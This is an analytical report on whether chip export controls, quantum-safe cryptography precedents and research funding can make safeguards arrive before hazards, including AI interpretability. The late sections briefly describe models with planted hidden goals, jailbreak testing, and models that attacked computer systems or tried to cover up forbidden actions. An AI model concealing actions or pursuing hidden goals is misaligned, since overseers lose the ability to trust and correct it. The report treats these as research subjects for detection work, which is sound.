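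The November rule deals with a larger gap. Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). Sellers will also need new licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to see results.

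### Chinese chips and Chinese models

The controls have probably kept Chinese production of AI chips low. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. A month earlier, the Bureau had concluded that Huawei developed its chips in violation of the controls, so even these domestic chips seem to have relied on foreign technology. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the controls, lists three constraints on China: high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins memory and processors, and the processors themselves.

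Chinese AI models have stayed much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that they have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might reach nine months.

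The gap looks much smaller on other measures. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in its 2026 report, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures compare test scores, and they can be consistent with the estimates in months. For example, if the best score on a test rises from 90 to 93 in six months, a company six months behind trails by only about 3%.

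We can't tell how much of the seven-month gap between American and Chinese companies the controls caused. Epoch AI's figures begin after the controls did, and American companies also have far more money to spend. Without controls, the gap might have been three months, or it might have been the same. The gap also depends on American progress, so Chinese companies could speed up and still fall further behind.

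### Delay, diversion and self-sufficiency

People who argue about whether the controls "work" are often talking about different effects. A control causes *delay* if the target gets the technology later. *Diversion* means the target gets it by another route, such as smuggling or renting, and *induced self-sufficiency* means the target learns to make its own. All three can happen at once, and diversion and self-sufficiency shorten the delay.

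A rough calculation shows how diversion does this. Suppose the computing power that a company can use grows by a factor of *g* each year, and controls cut it by a factor of *k*. The company then reaches any given level later by

delay in years = log *k* ÷ log *g*

If *g* is 4 and controls leave the company with a quarter of the chips it would have had, the company is a year late. If it rents enough chips abroad to get back to half, the delay falls to six months. More efficient training reduces the delay further.

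There is good evidence that banned chips are being diverted to Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, then probably China's most capable model. Chris McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports the White House's claim that Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. Moonshot also allegedly used *distillation*, which means training a model on a rival model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Distillation replaces only part of the expensive training process. McGuire puts China six to eight months behind the United States and thinks that keeping even this position has made it more dependent on American technology.

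CSIS, an American think tank, puts more weight on self-sufficiency. Its paper *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes limited progress in constraining Chinese AI but says the controls have clearly accelerated the push for a domestic chip industry. The Chinese government had already set out in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030, so some of the later investment would have happened anyway. McGuire and CSIS could both be right if Chinese companies need American chips today and are working hard to do without them later.

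The best causal evidence on self-sufficiency comes from an earlier American rule. In 2006 the government proposed restricting 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, and it removed 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods from the removed categories.

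Relative to the comparison group, the affected companies' imports of restricted goods from America fell by about 90%, and their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55%. They had found some other suppliers, but not nearly enough to make up for the lost American imports. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patent applications as before.

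The American government had kept the goods with the most military value on the list, and China may have most wanted to make those goods at home regardless of the rule. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they matched companies with similar histories, which makes this explanation less likely but can't rule it out. Patents also don't show when a Chinese substitute first worked. The study is therefore strong evidence that controls raise research activity in the target country, but weaker evidence that they bring a substitute forward. Advanced chips are harder to copy than most of the goods on the 2007 list.

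Controls can also slow the country that imposes them. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers dropped Chinese customers, including some the controls did not target. Another version of the paper, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, adds that the suppliers struggled to replace those customers. The suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value, became less profitable and employed fewer people.

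Export controls may reduce research by lowering chip companies' profits. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) makes this argument for keeping chip controls to a minimum, and estimates that American companies would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year of a complete break with China. In its model, companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan pick up most of those sales and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion, so at first China mostly switches suppliers rather than becoming self-sufficient. The estimate is a projection, and Nvidia, at least, has had no shortage of money for research.

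The biggest limitation of these controls is that they do not delay the first arrival of a hazardous AI capability. American companies develop such capabilities first, and the controls affect only how soon Chinese companies follow. That delay still matters because many Chinese developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards fairly easily. If controls widen the gap from five months to seven, defenders have two more months to prepare before a capability becomes available to everyone.

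### How shortages redirect invention

The American Civil War is one of the clearest tests of how inventors respond when a supply disappears. British mills had bought most of their cotton from the American South. When the war cut off this supply, they turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), the economist Walker Hanlon shows that British inventors then patented many more machines for cleaning and preparing Indian cotton. As mills adopted the machines, the price of Indian cotton recovered relative to American cotton, even though India was supplying much more.

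These inventors made the inferior material more useful rather than trying to copy American cotton. Chinese AI companies seem to have done something similar. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, they have concentrated on getting more out of less computing power, while American companies rely on plentiful chips. A control on a hazardous technology may therefore encourage its targets to find cheaper ways to build it, which others can copy.

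A blockade can also protect local industry. Liu and colleagues cite Réka Juhász's work on the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade kept British goods out of parts of France. Mechanised cotton spinning spread in France as a result, and the effects on industry lasted.

In 2010 China imposed a restriction of its own when it sharply cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. According to Liu and colleagues, Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that the cuts led to new sources of supply and more innovation worldwide in industries that depend on these metals. But fifteen years later other countries still depended on China, though less than before. In July 2025 the American government lifted new restrictions on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

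### When do restrictions hold?

Sandberg reviews many bans and finds none that was completely effective. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the rule. The bans on human reproductive cloning have held mostly because there is so little demand. Controls on nuclear weapons have slowed their spread partly because the materials and key components are hard to make, though he gives more credit to political pressure. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and secretly, as with recreational drugs.

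The "chip controls" cover several things that do very differently on this test.

| Technology | Large and visible? | Do few people want it? | One point of control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption software | No | No | No |
| Satellites | Yes | No | No, Europe sold them too |
| The most advanced chipmaking machines | Yes | No | Nearly, with one Dutch manufacturer |
| AI chips | The factories are, the chips are not | No | Partly, with few makers but many resellers and data centres |
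| Trained AI models | Training is, copying is not | No | No, once a developer publishes the weights |

Chipmaking machines come closest to meeting the conditions. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each is about the size of a bus, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. This control may well have delayed China's most advanced chips by years. Controls cover older machines less well. *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were still warning of gaps that year.

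The chips themselves are harder to control because they are small and valuable, and renting one abroad is as good as owning it. Demand is also enormous, so people have a strong reason to use any gap in the rules.

Having a single body in charge helps less if that body keeps reversing its decisions. In 2025 the American government banned a chip, allowed it again and took a share of the revenue, all within five months. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that in the months before November 2026, while the new data-centre rule was pending, the head of the Bureau was pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster. A funder who needs four more years to finish a safeguard could not safely rely on controls like these.

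## Has a defence ever been ready before its threat?

Quantum-safe encryption is the best example. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption on the internet, and the American government published the first replacement standards in 2024, when nobody had such a computer. Sandberg calls this a clear case of differential technology development. But many systems still use the old encryption, and the replacement might have come first without any special effort.

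### A very exact warning

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a method by which a quantum computer could quickly find the prime factors of a large number. Most secure connections begin with *public-key cryptography*, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that other people can read. One common system, RSA, is secure only because ordinary computers take far too long to factor large numbers. Elliptic-curve systems, such as the widely used P-256, rely on a related problem that Shor's method also solves. Longer keys help very little, because the number of steps in Shor's method grows roughly with the cube of the key length. Doubling the key length makes the attack take only about eight times as long.

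Cryptographers therefore knew exactly which problems to avoid, and they had somewhere to start. Robert McEliece had published a scheme in 1978 that still has no known fast quantum attack, though its keys are about a thousand times larger than RSA's. In 2005 Oded Regev proposed a more practical basis, called learning with errors. In simplified form, the public key consists of a table of numbers *A* and a list *b*, where

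*b* = *As* + *e*

Here *s* is the secret and *e* is a list of small random errors. Nobody knows a fast way to find *s* when the errors are included, even on a quantum computer, though school algebra would be enough without them.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects America's classified systems and breaks other countries' codes, was encouraging work on cryptography designed to resist quantum computers by 2015, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for such schemes, with no prize money. Teams from around the world submitted 69 complete entries, which anyone could try to break.

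The attacks eliminated several entries. NIST chose four schemes in July 2022, and within weeks researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a laptop. NIST finalised its first standards on 13 August 2024. They include ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures that prove who sent a message. Both are related to Regev's scheme. NIST also approved a signature scheme that relies on different mathematics, and in March 2025 it chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

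### HAWK

NIST had meanwhile asked for more signature schemes, and one of the candidates, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

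HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they did not know whether anyone could find it. One of the AI agents working on the problem dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, a roughly 67-million-fold reduction. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. DoNews (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

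Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack harmed no one. The purpose of a competition is to find such flaws early. But two years of expert review can miss a serious flaw. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have had more scrutiny than HAWK, but nobody has proved that they are secure.

### Why the real deadline is adoption

A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer is available. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report. So a message is at risk if

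*t* + *L* > *Q*

where *t* is the year somebody sends it, *L* is the number of years it must stay secret, and *Q* is the year a codebreaking quantum computer arrives. Suppose *Q* is 2040. A medical record that must stay private for 25 years was already at risk if a hospital sent it with the old encryption after 2015, nine years before NIST published its standards. For a business plan that matters for only five years, the old encryption is good enough until 2035.

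Signatures are less urgent because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. An American executive order of June 2026 reflects this difference. It requires the government's most important systems to use quantum-safe keys by 2030 and quantum-safe signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish.

Web traffic shifted quickly toward quantum-safe encryption because a few companies control most browsers and servers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the connections people made to its network used quantum-safe key exchange. The share was probably higher by late 2026. This key exchange protects messages against later decryption by a quantum computer, but nearly all websites still proved their identity with older signatures that such a computer could forge.

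Other systems are much further behind. In *Where else does P-256 live?*, Hurst (2026) looked for P-256 outside the web and found it in 16 of the 19 top-level certificates behind American caller identification and 21 of the 24 behind mobile driving licences. The organisation that manages the internet's address system plans to create its first top-level P-256 key in April 2027, about six weeks after Google Chrome is due to stop trusting website certificates that depend on such keys. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* (Tom's Hardware).

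### How close are the quantum computers?

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 Gidney had found a way to do it with fewer than a million. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits. Matishak and Martin report that in December 2026 experts still thought quantum computers were years from use outside research laboratories.

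The gap is still large, but better algorithms cut the requirement about twentyfold in six years without any change in hardware. A funder who tracked only the number of qubits would have missed this.

AI may also have created a second route to the same hazard. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the cryptography, but said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

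Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's list of systems to replace that P-256 and similar curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because older NSA guidance already preferred larger keys. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may just mean that an attack is faster than it should be. The question is unsettled, but if Valsorda is right, the old encryption could fail years before anyone has a large quantum computer. The replacement would still have arrived first, but many organisations would not have installed it.

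Unreleased Claude models have also found a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which Anthropic published on 30 November. As the lattice's main dimension *n* grows, the attack takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, far fewer than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength in another way. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by 21 cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 operations, which makes the attack useless in practice. The group expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends continuing the switch and pairing schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

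At least one company has tried to slow the hazard as well. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The delay may be short if other companies continue, and cryptographers use the same research to find out whether the new schemes are sound.

### Would it have come first anyway?

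Somebody would probably have invented quantum-safe encryption without NIST's competition. McEliece's scheme is older than Shor's method. Google tested a lattice scheme in Chrome in 2016, before the competition had any entries. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, made a quantum-safe method its default in April 2022, before NIST chose its winners.

The competition more likely sped up agreement on which schemes to trust. Banks and governments rarely install encryption without a standard, and companies need their products to work together. Without NIST, a common standard might have taken another five or ten years, though this is a guess. A delay that long could determine whether most systems switch before a quantum computer arrives, so the competition may still prove to have changed which comes first. Public money has also supported development of the threat, since American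 intelligence agencies have funded research on quantum computers since the 1990s.

### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans and car air conditioners. Nobody recognised the hazard until about forty years later, in 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

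Substitutes for CFCs were ready before regulation for spray cans, but not for car air conditioners. Manufacturers already had other propellants when the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. For refrigeration, the chemical company DuPont studied substitutes in the 1970s and had promising candidates, but it stopped around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. It started again in 1986, after British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The main substitute for car air conditioners, HFC-134a, went on sale around 1990, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

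HFC-134a, the main refrigerant substitute, arrived after the first agreement but before the full ban. The economist Eugenie Dugoua found that patents and papers on CFC substitutes rose sharply after the Montreal Protocol, which is evidence against the common view that governments agreed because the substitutes were ready. Companies knew roughly what to make, but had no buyers for a more expensive chemical until governments created a market for it. HFC-134a also turned out to need replacing, because it warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

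### Asteroid defence

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and had done so by about 2011. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. That was the first time anyone had deliberately changed an asteroid's path.

The defence is far from complete. Congress asked NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by 2025. DART also changed its target's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second. As a rule of thumb, a push moves an asteroid off course by about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time left before impact. A push as small as DART's would take about 25 years to move an asteroid by the radius of the Earth, so early detection matters as much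 as the strength of the push.

This defence came first largely because the threat is so rare. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. A comet's collision with Jupiter drew attention to the danger 28 years before DART, and the chance of an asteroid that size hitting the Earth in that time was about one in 18,000. Studying asteroids also doesn't make them hit sooner. The hazard is natural, so this isn't a case of putting one technology before another, though Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that people who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

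### Locks on nuclear weapons

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. This was 17 years after the United States used atomic bombs, but only about five years after sealed, ready-to-use weapons began arriving in Europe in the late 1950s. The shorter gap is the better measure of how late the locks were, because in the early years crews often kept a bomb's nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon, which made unauthorised use difficult. In December 1960 members of Congress found some of the sealed weapons on allied aircraft with a single young American soldier on guard.

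Engineers could build a working lock for nuclear weapons soon after somebody asked for one. Adoption took longer because officers feared that a lock might stop them from firing in a war. American missile submarines did not get a comparable system until the 1990s, and until 1998 British air crews armed their nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock.

### What the early defences have in common

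| Safeguard | First clear warning | Threat arrives | Safeguard works | Could people test it without the threat? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum-safe encryption | 1994 | Quantum computers: not yet | By 2024 | Mostly, by trying to break it |
| CFC substitutes for car air conditioners | 1974 | 1930s, with the first CFCs | About 1990 | Yes |
| Asteroid deflection | 1980s | Could be any year | 2022, in one test | Yes, on a harmless asteroid |
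| Nuclear weapon locks | Late 1950s | Late 1950s, with sealed weapons | 1962 | No, a lock has to fit the weapon |

In the two cases where the defence came first, people could describe the threat precisely, had decades of warning and could test the safeguard before the threat appeared. Cryptographers found the weaknesses in SIKE and HAWK without using a quantum computer. These conditions are not sufficient, though. By the mid-1970s scientists could describe the danger from CFCs fairly precisely and engineers could test substitutes in any refrigerator, yet little happened until companies expected a ban.

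Quantum-safe encryption is the only safeguard that people finished before the technology it guards against became dangerous, and even there it is unclear whether the competition changed the order. Coronavirus research before 2020 provided only part of a defence, because it produced a vaccine design but no vaccine. There may be other successes that few people remember, because a defence that works in time prevents the disaster. But a funder who expects to finish a safeguard first has very few precedents, and the best of them has taken more than thirty years so far.

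## Can funding bring AI interpretability and evaluation forward?

Outside funders have committed tens of millions of pounds to AI safety research since 2024, but there is little sign so far that their money has brought interpretability or evaluation forward. AI companies did most of the recent interpretability research themselves, and one of the monitoring methods they rely on is getting weaker as models improve.

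### What would arrival mean?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons, and for every word or word fragment, each neuron produces a number called its activation. Training sets the connections between neurons automatically, so nobody writes the rules the model follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how they lead to the answer. They can check a guess by changing an activation. When Anthropic's researchers increased the activity representing the Golden Gate Bridge in one Claude model, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

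Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others measure what it will do if it has the chance, such as whether it lies about a task it failed to finish.

Funders need a milestone to judge whether interpretability has arrived, and a good one is reliably detecting a hidden goal planted in a model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar exercise. One team deliberately trained a flaw into a model, and other teams tried to find it. Some of the teams that succeeded used interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's published account, three of the four teams succeeded, and the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

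Testing a tool on a single model can't show that it detects hidden goals reliably. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of them, researchers would have to test it on 59 different models with hidden goals without a miss, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. False alarms matter too. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and the tool catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the others. Only about 16% of the models it flags will have a hidden goal.

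Researchers can run this test without waiting for a dangerous model, just as cryptographers tested quantum-safe encryption without a quantum computer. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed gradually during training.

An evaluation has arrived when it can show, before a company releases a model, whether the model has a particular dangerous ability or habit. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of a dated milestone. The company already paid outsiders for "jailbreaks", ways to trick a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all those outsiders combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it finished on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged its own success,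 which weakens the evidence, but the goal is specific enough that an outsider could check it.

### The targets and the money

Amodei wrote that people can't stop AI progress but can change "the order in which things are built". He wanted interpretability to mature before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a dependable "MRI for AI" that could find faults even in very advanced models.

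By Amodei's own dates, the scan would come too late. He expected it in five to ten years from April 2025, so between 2030 and 2035, but thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. That would leave a gap of at least three years. He hoped that export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, which they could use for interpretability. On these dates, that lead would shorten the gap but not close it. The goal for 2027 could be met in time, but it is much more modest. Anthropic also had a long way to go. It had found over 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that each stand for a concept, in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

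The White House adopted similar aims in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. According to IAPS, a think tank, the plan includes a DARPA programme on interpretability, robustness and *control*, meaning ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. The American Institute of Physics reports that the plan also recommends that agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology support model testing. The plan gave no budget for any of this. The following January, the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing on how to carry out the plan and what might get in the way. Joe O'Brien of IAPS wanted the new research to include questions that companies neglect, such as what happens when many AI agents interact. Evidence from earlier programmes supports him, since money tends to achieve most where few people are working.

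Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, runs the Alignment Project, which funds interpretability and other research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The UK government announced the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, grants of up to £1 million each, and up to £5 million of computing credits from Amazon (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI later gave about £5.6 million and Microsoft added more, bringing the total above £27 million by February 2026, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The first round included more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, so the average grant was roughly £450,000.

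In *Our priority research areas*, AISI told researchers to expect a second round of applications in summer 2026. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The change matters because scientists considering a move into this field have as much reason to want steady funding as solar companies had to want steady subsidies.

### Why ARIA cancelled an £18 million award

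The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder partly modelled on DARPA, openly asked whether its money would make a difference and decided that some of it would not. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024, is about *formal verification* rather than interpretability. Engineers write down exactly what a system must and must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the system complies.

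ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single team to develop the machine learning that this needed. It stopped the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would come soon "by default", and that he would probably have chosen no team. In effect, he judged that the £18 million would not make the technology arrive much sooner.

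ARIA moved the money to software for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled a second call, for uses of verified AI in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had rested on the hypothesis that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, and that progress had proved this wrong. In *Safeguarded AI*, the new plan she published as director in May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that governments had become less likely to agree in time to require powerful AI to pass through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027.

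The cancellations were probably good decisions. ARIA could still spend the £18 million elsewhere, whereas a funder with a signed contract might have paid for something that AI companies were about to produce anyway. Two of the programme's main assumptions failed within about two years, which shows how hard it is to plan a four-year safety programme around a technology that changes this fast.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

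DARPA had tried to make AI easier to understand before, in its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users understand an AI system's decisions and trust it to the right degree (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). DARPA funded models that were easier to explain, better ways to present the explanations, and research on the psychology of explanation. The military reason, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), was that autonomous systems would be less effective if they could not explain themselves to their users.

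The research teams tested their explanations on users, who generally preferred systems that explained themselves. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and complicated ones could hinder it. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

An explanation that users like can still be false. Many teams used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the connections of trained networks and found that some popular methods still produced much the same heatmaps, so those heatmaps could not have been showing what the networks had learned.

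Another method was closer to today's research. The outline of a talk on the programme, in Class Central's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists Network Dissection, which tests what individual neurons in an image model detect. Researchers take images in which people have marked every lamp, dog or tree, and find the area where a neuron is most active. They then calculate

score = area in both ÷ area in either

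If a neuron is active over 100 pixels, the lamps cover 200, and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 60 ÷ 240, or 0.25. A high score suggests that the neuron detects lamps.

Researchers who study the neurons of language models still cite this work, but DARPA probably did not pay for the original version, because David Bau and colleagues published the method in 2017, about when the programme started. DARPA did help to fund some of Bau's later research. Most of the tools that companies now use on language models came from other work. Amodei traces them to research that Chris Olah began at Google and continued at OpenAI and Anthropic, though he admits that his account reflects what he saw himself.

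The DARPA programme therefore increased research activity and taught designers something about users, but there is little evidence that it brought forward the tools for finding hidden goals in AI systems. DARPA set its aims in 2015, years before large language models became the main concern, when hardly anyone could have described the hazard.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

For several years, many researchers thought it was hopeless to study language models one neuron at a time. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. Anthropic found its 30 million features this way.

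In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that he and others had misread the evidence. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in one open language model, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models and tests, and Cammarata warns that his 2026 figure depends on what counts as a single job, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

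Some of the change comes from better tools, and some from ordinary improvements to the networks. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it with standard design changes, keeping the same size and training data, and 99–100% of them became easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those changes to help deep networks learn, not to make them easier to interpret.

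In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea more closely on one model. When they switched off the weakest 92% of activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and distinguishing between passages on similar subjects would be harder.

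Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, after looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it added the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

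*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from inneratom-ai (2026), points to a remaining problem of scale. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per word fragment to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per word fragment | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
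| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but they have so many more that the number they need still rises. This does not contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. Every neuron might be readable, yet there could still be too many for a person to read. The work would then depend on AI agents, as it already does at Goodfire, and people would have to trust the agents' reports.

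The dispute also matters for funding. If Cammarata is right, much of the effort since 2023 went into working around a problem that mostly did not exist, and a larger budget for the favoured method would have paid for more of the same. A modest grant to someone still studying neurons might have saved more time. Inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay, that neurons could give compact and accurate accounts of how a model works. Wartime officials backed both routes to penicillin, even though they favoured the one that turned out to be wrong.

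### From full understanding to finding faults

Two leading company teams have meanwhile given up full understanding as their main aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly. A year later, Jack Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in writing, and to find out why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

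Some of these partial tools already work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into open models, partly by comparing each altered model with its original. This comparison would not help with a goal that developed during a model's main training, because no clean original exists. In most cases, neurons also detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Perhaps the most useful result was that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

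This is progress towards the milestone of detecting a planted goal, but it falls well short of finding 59 out of 59, and even further short of detecting most of the problems that arise on their own.

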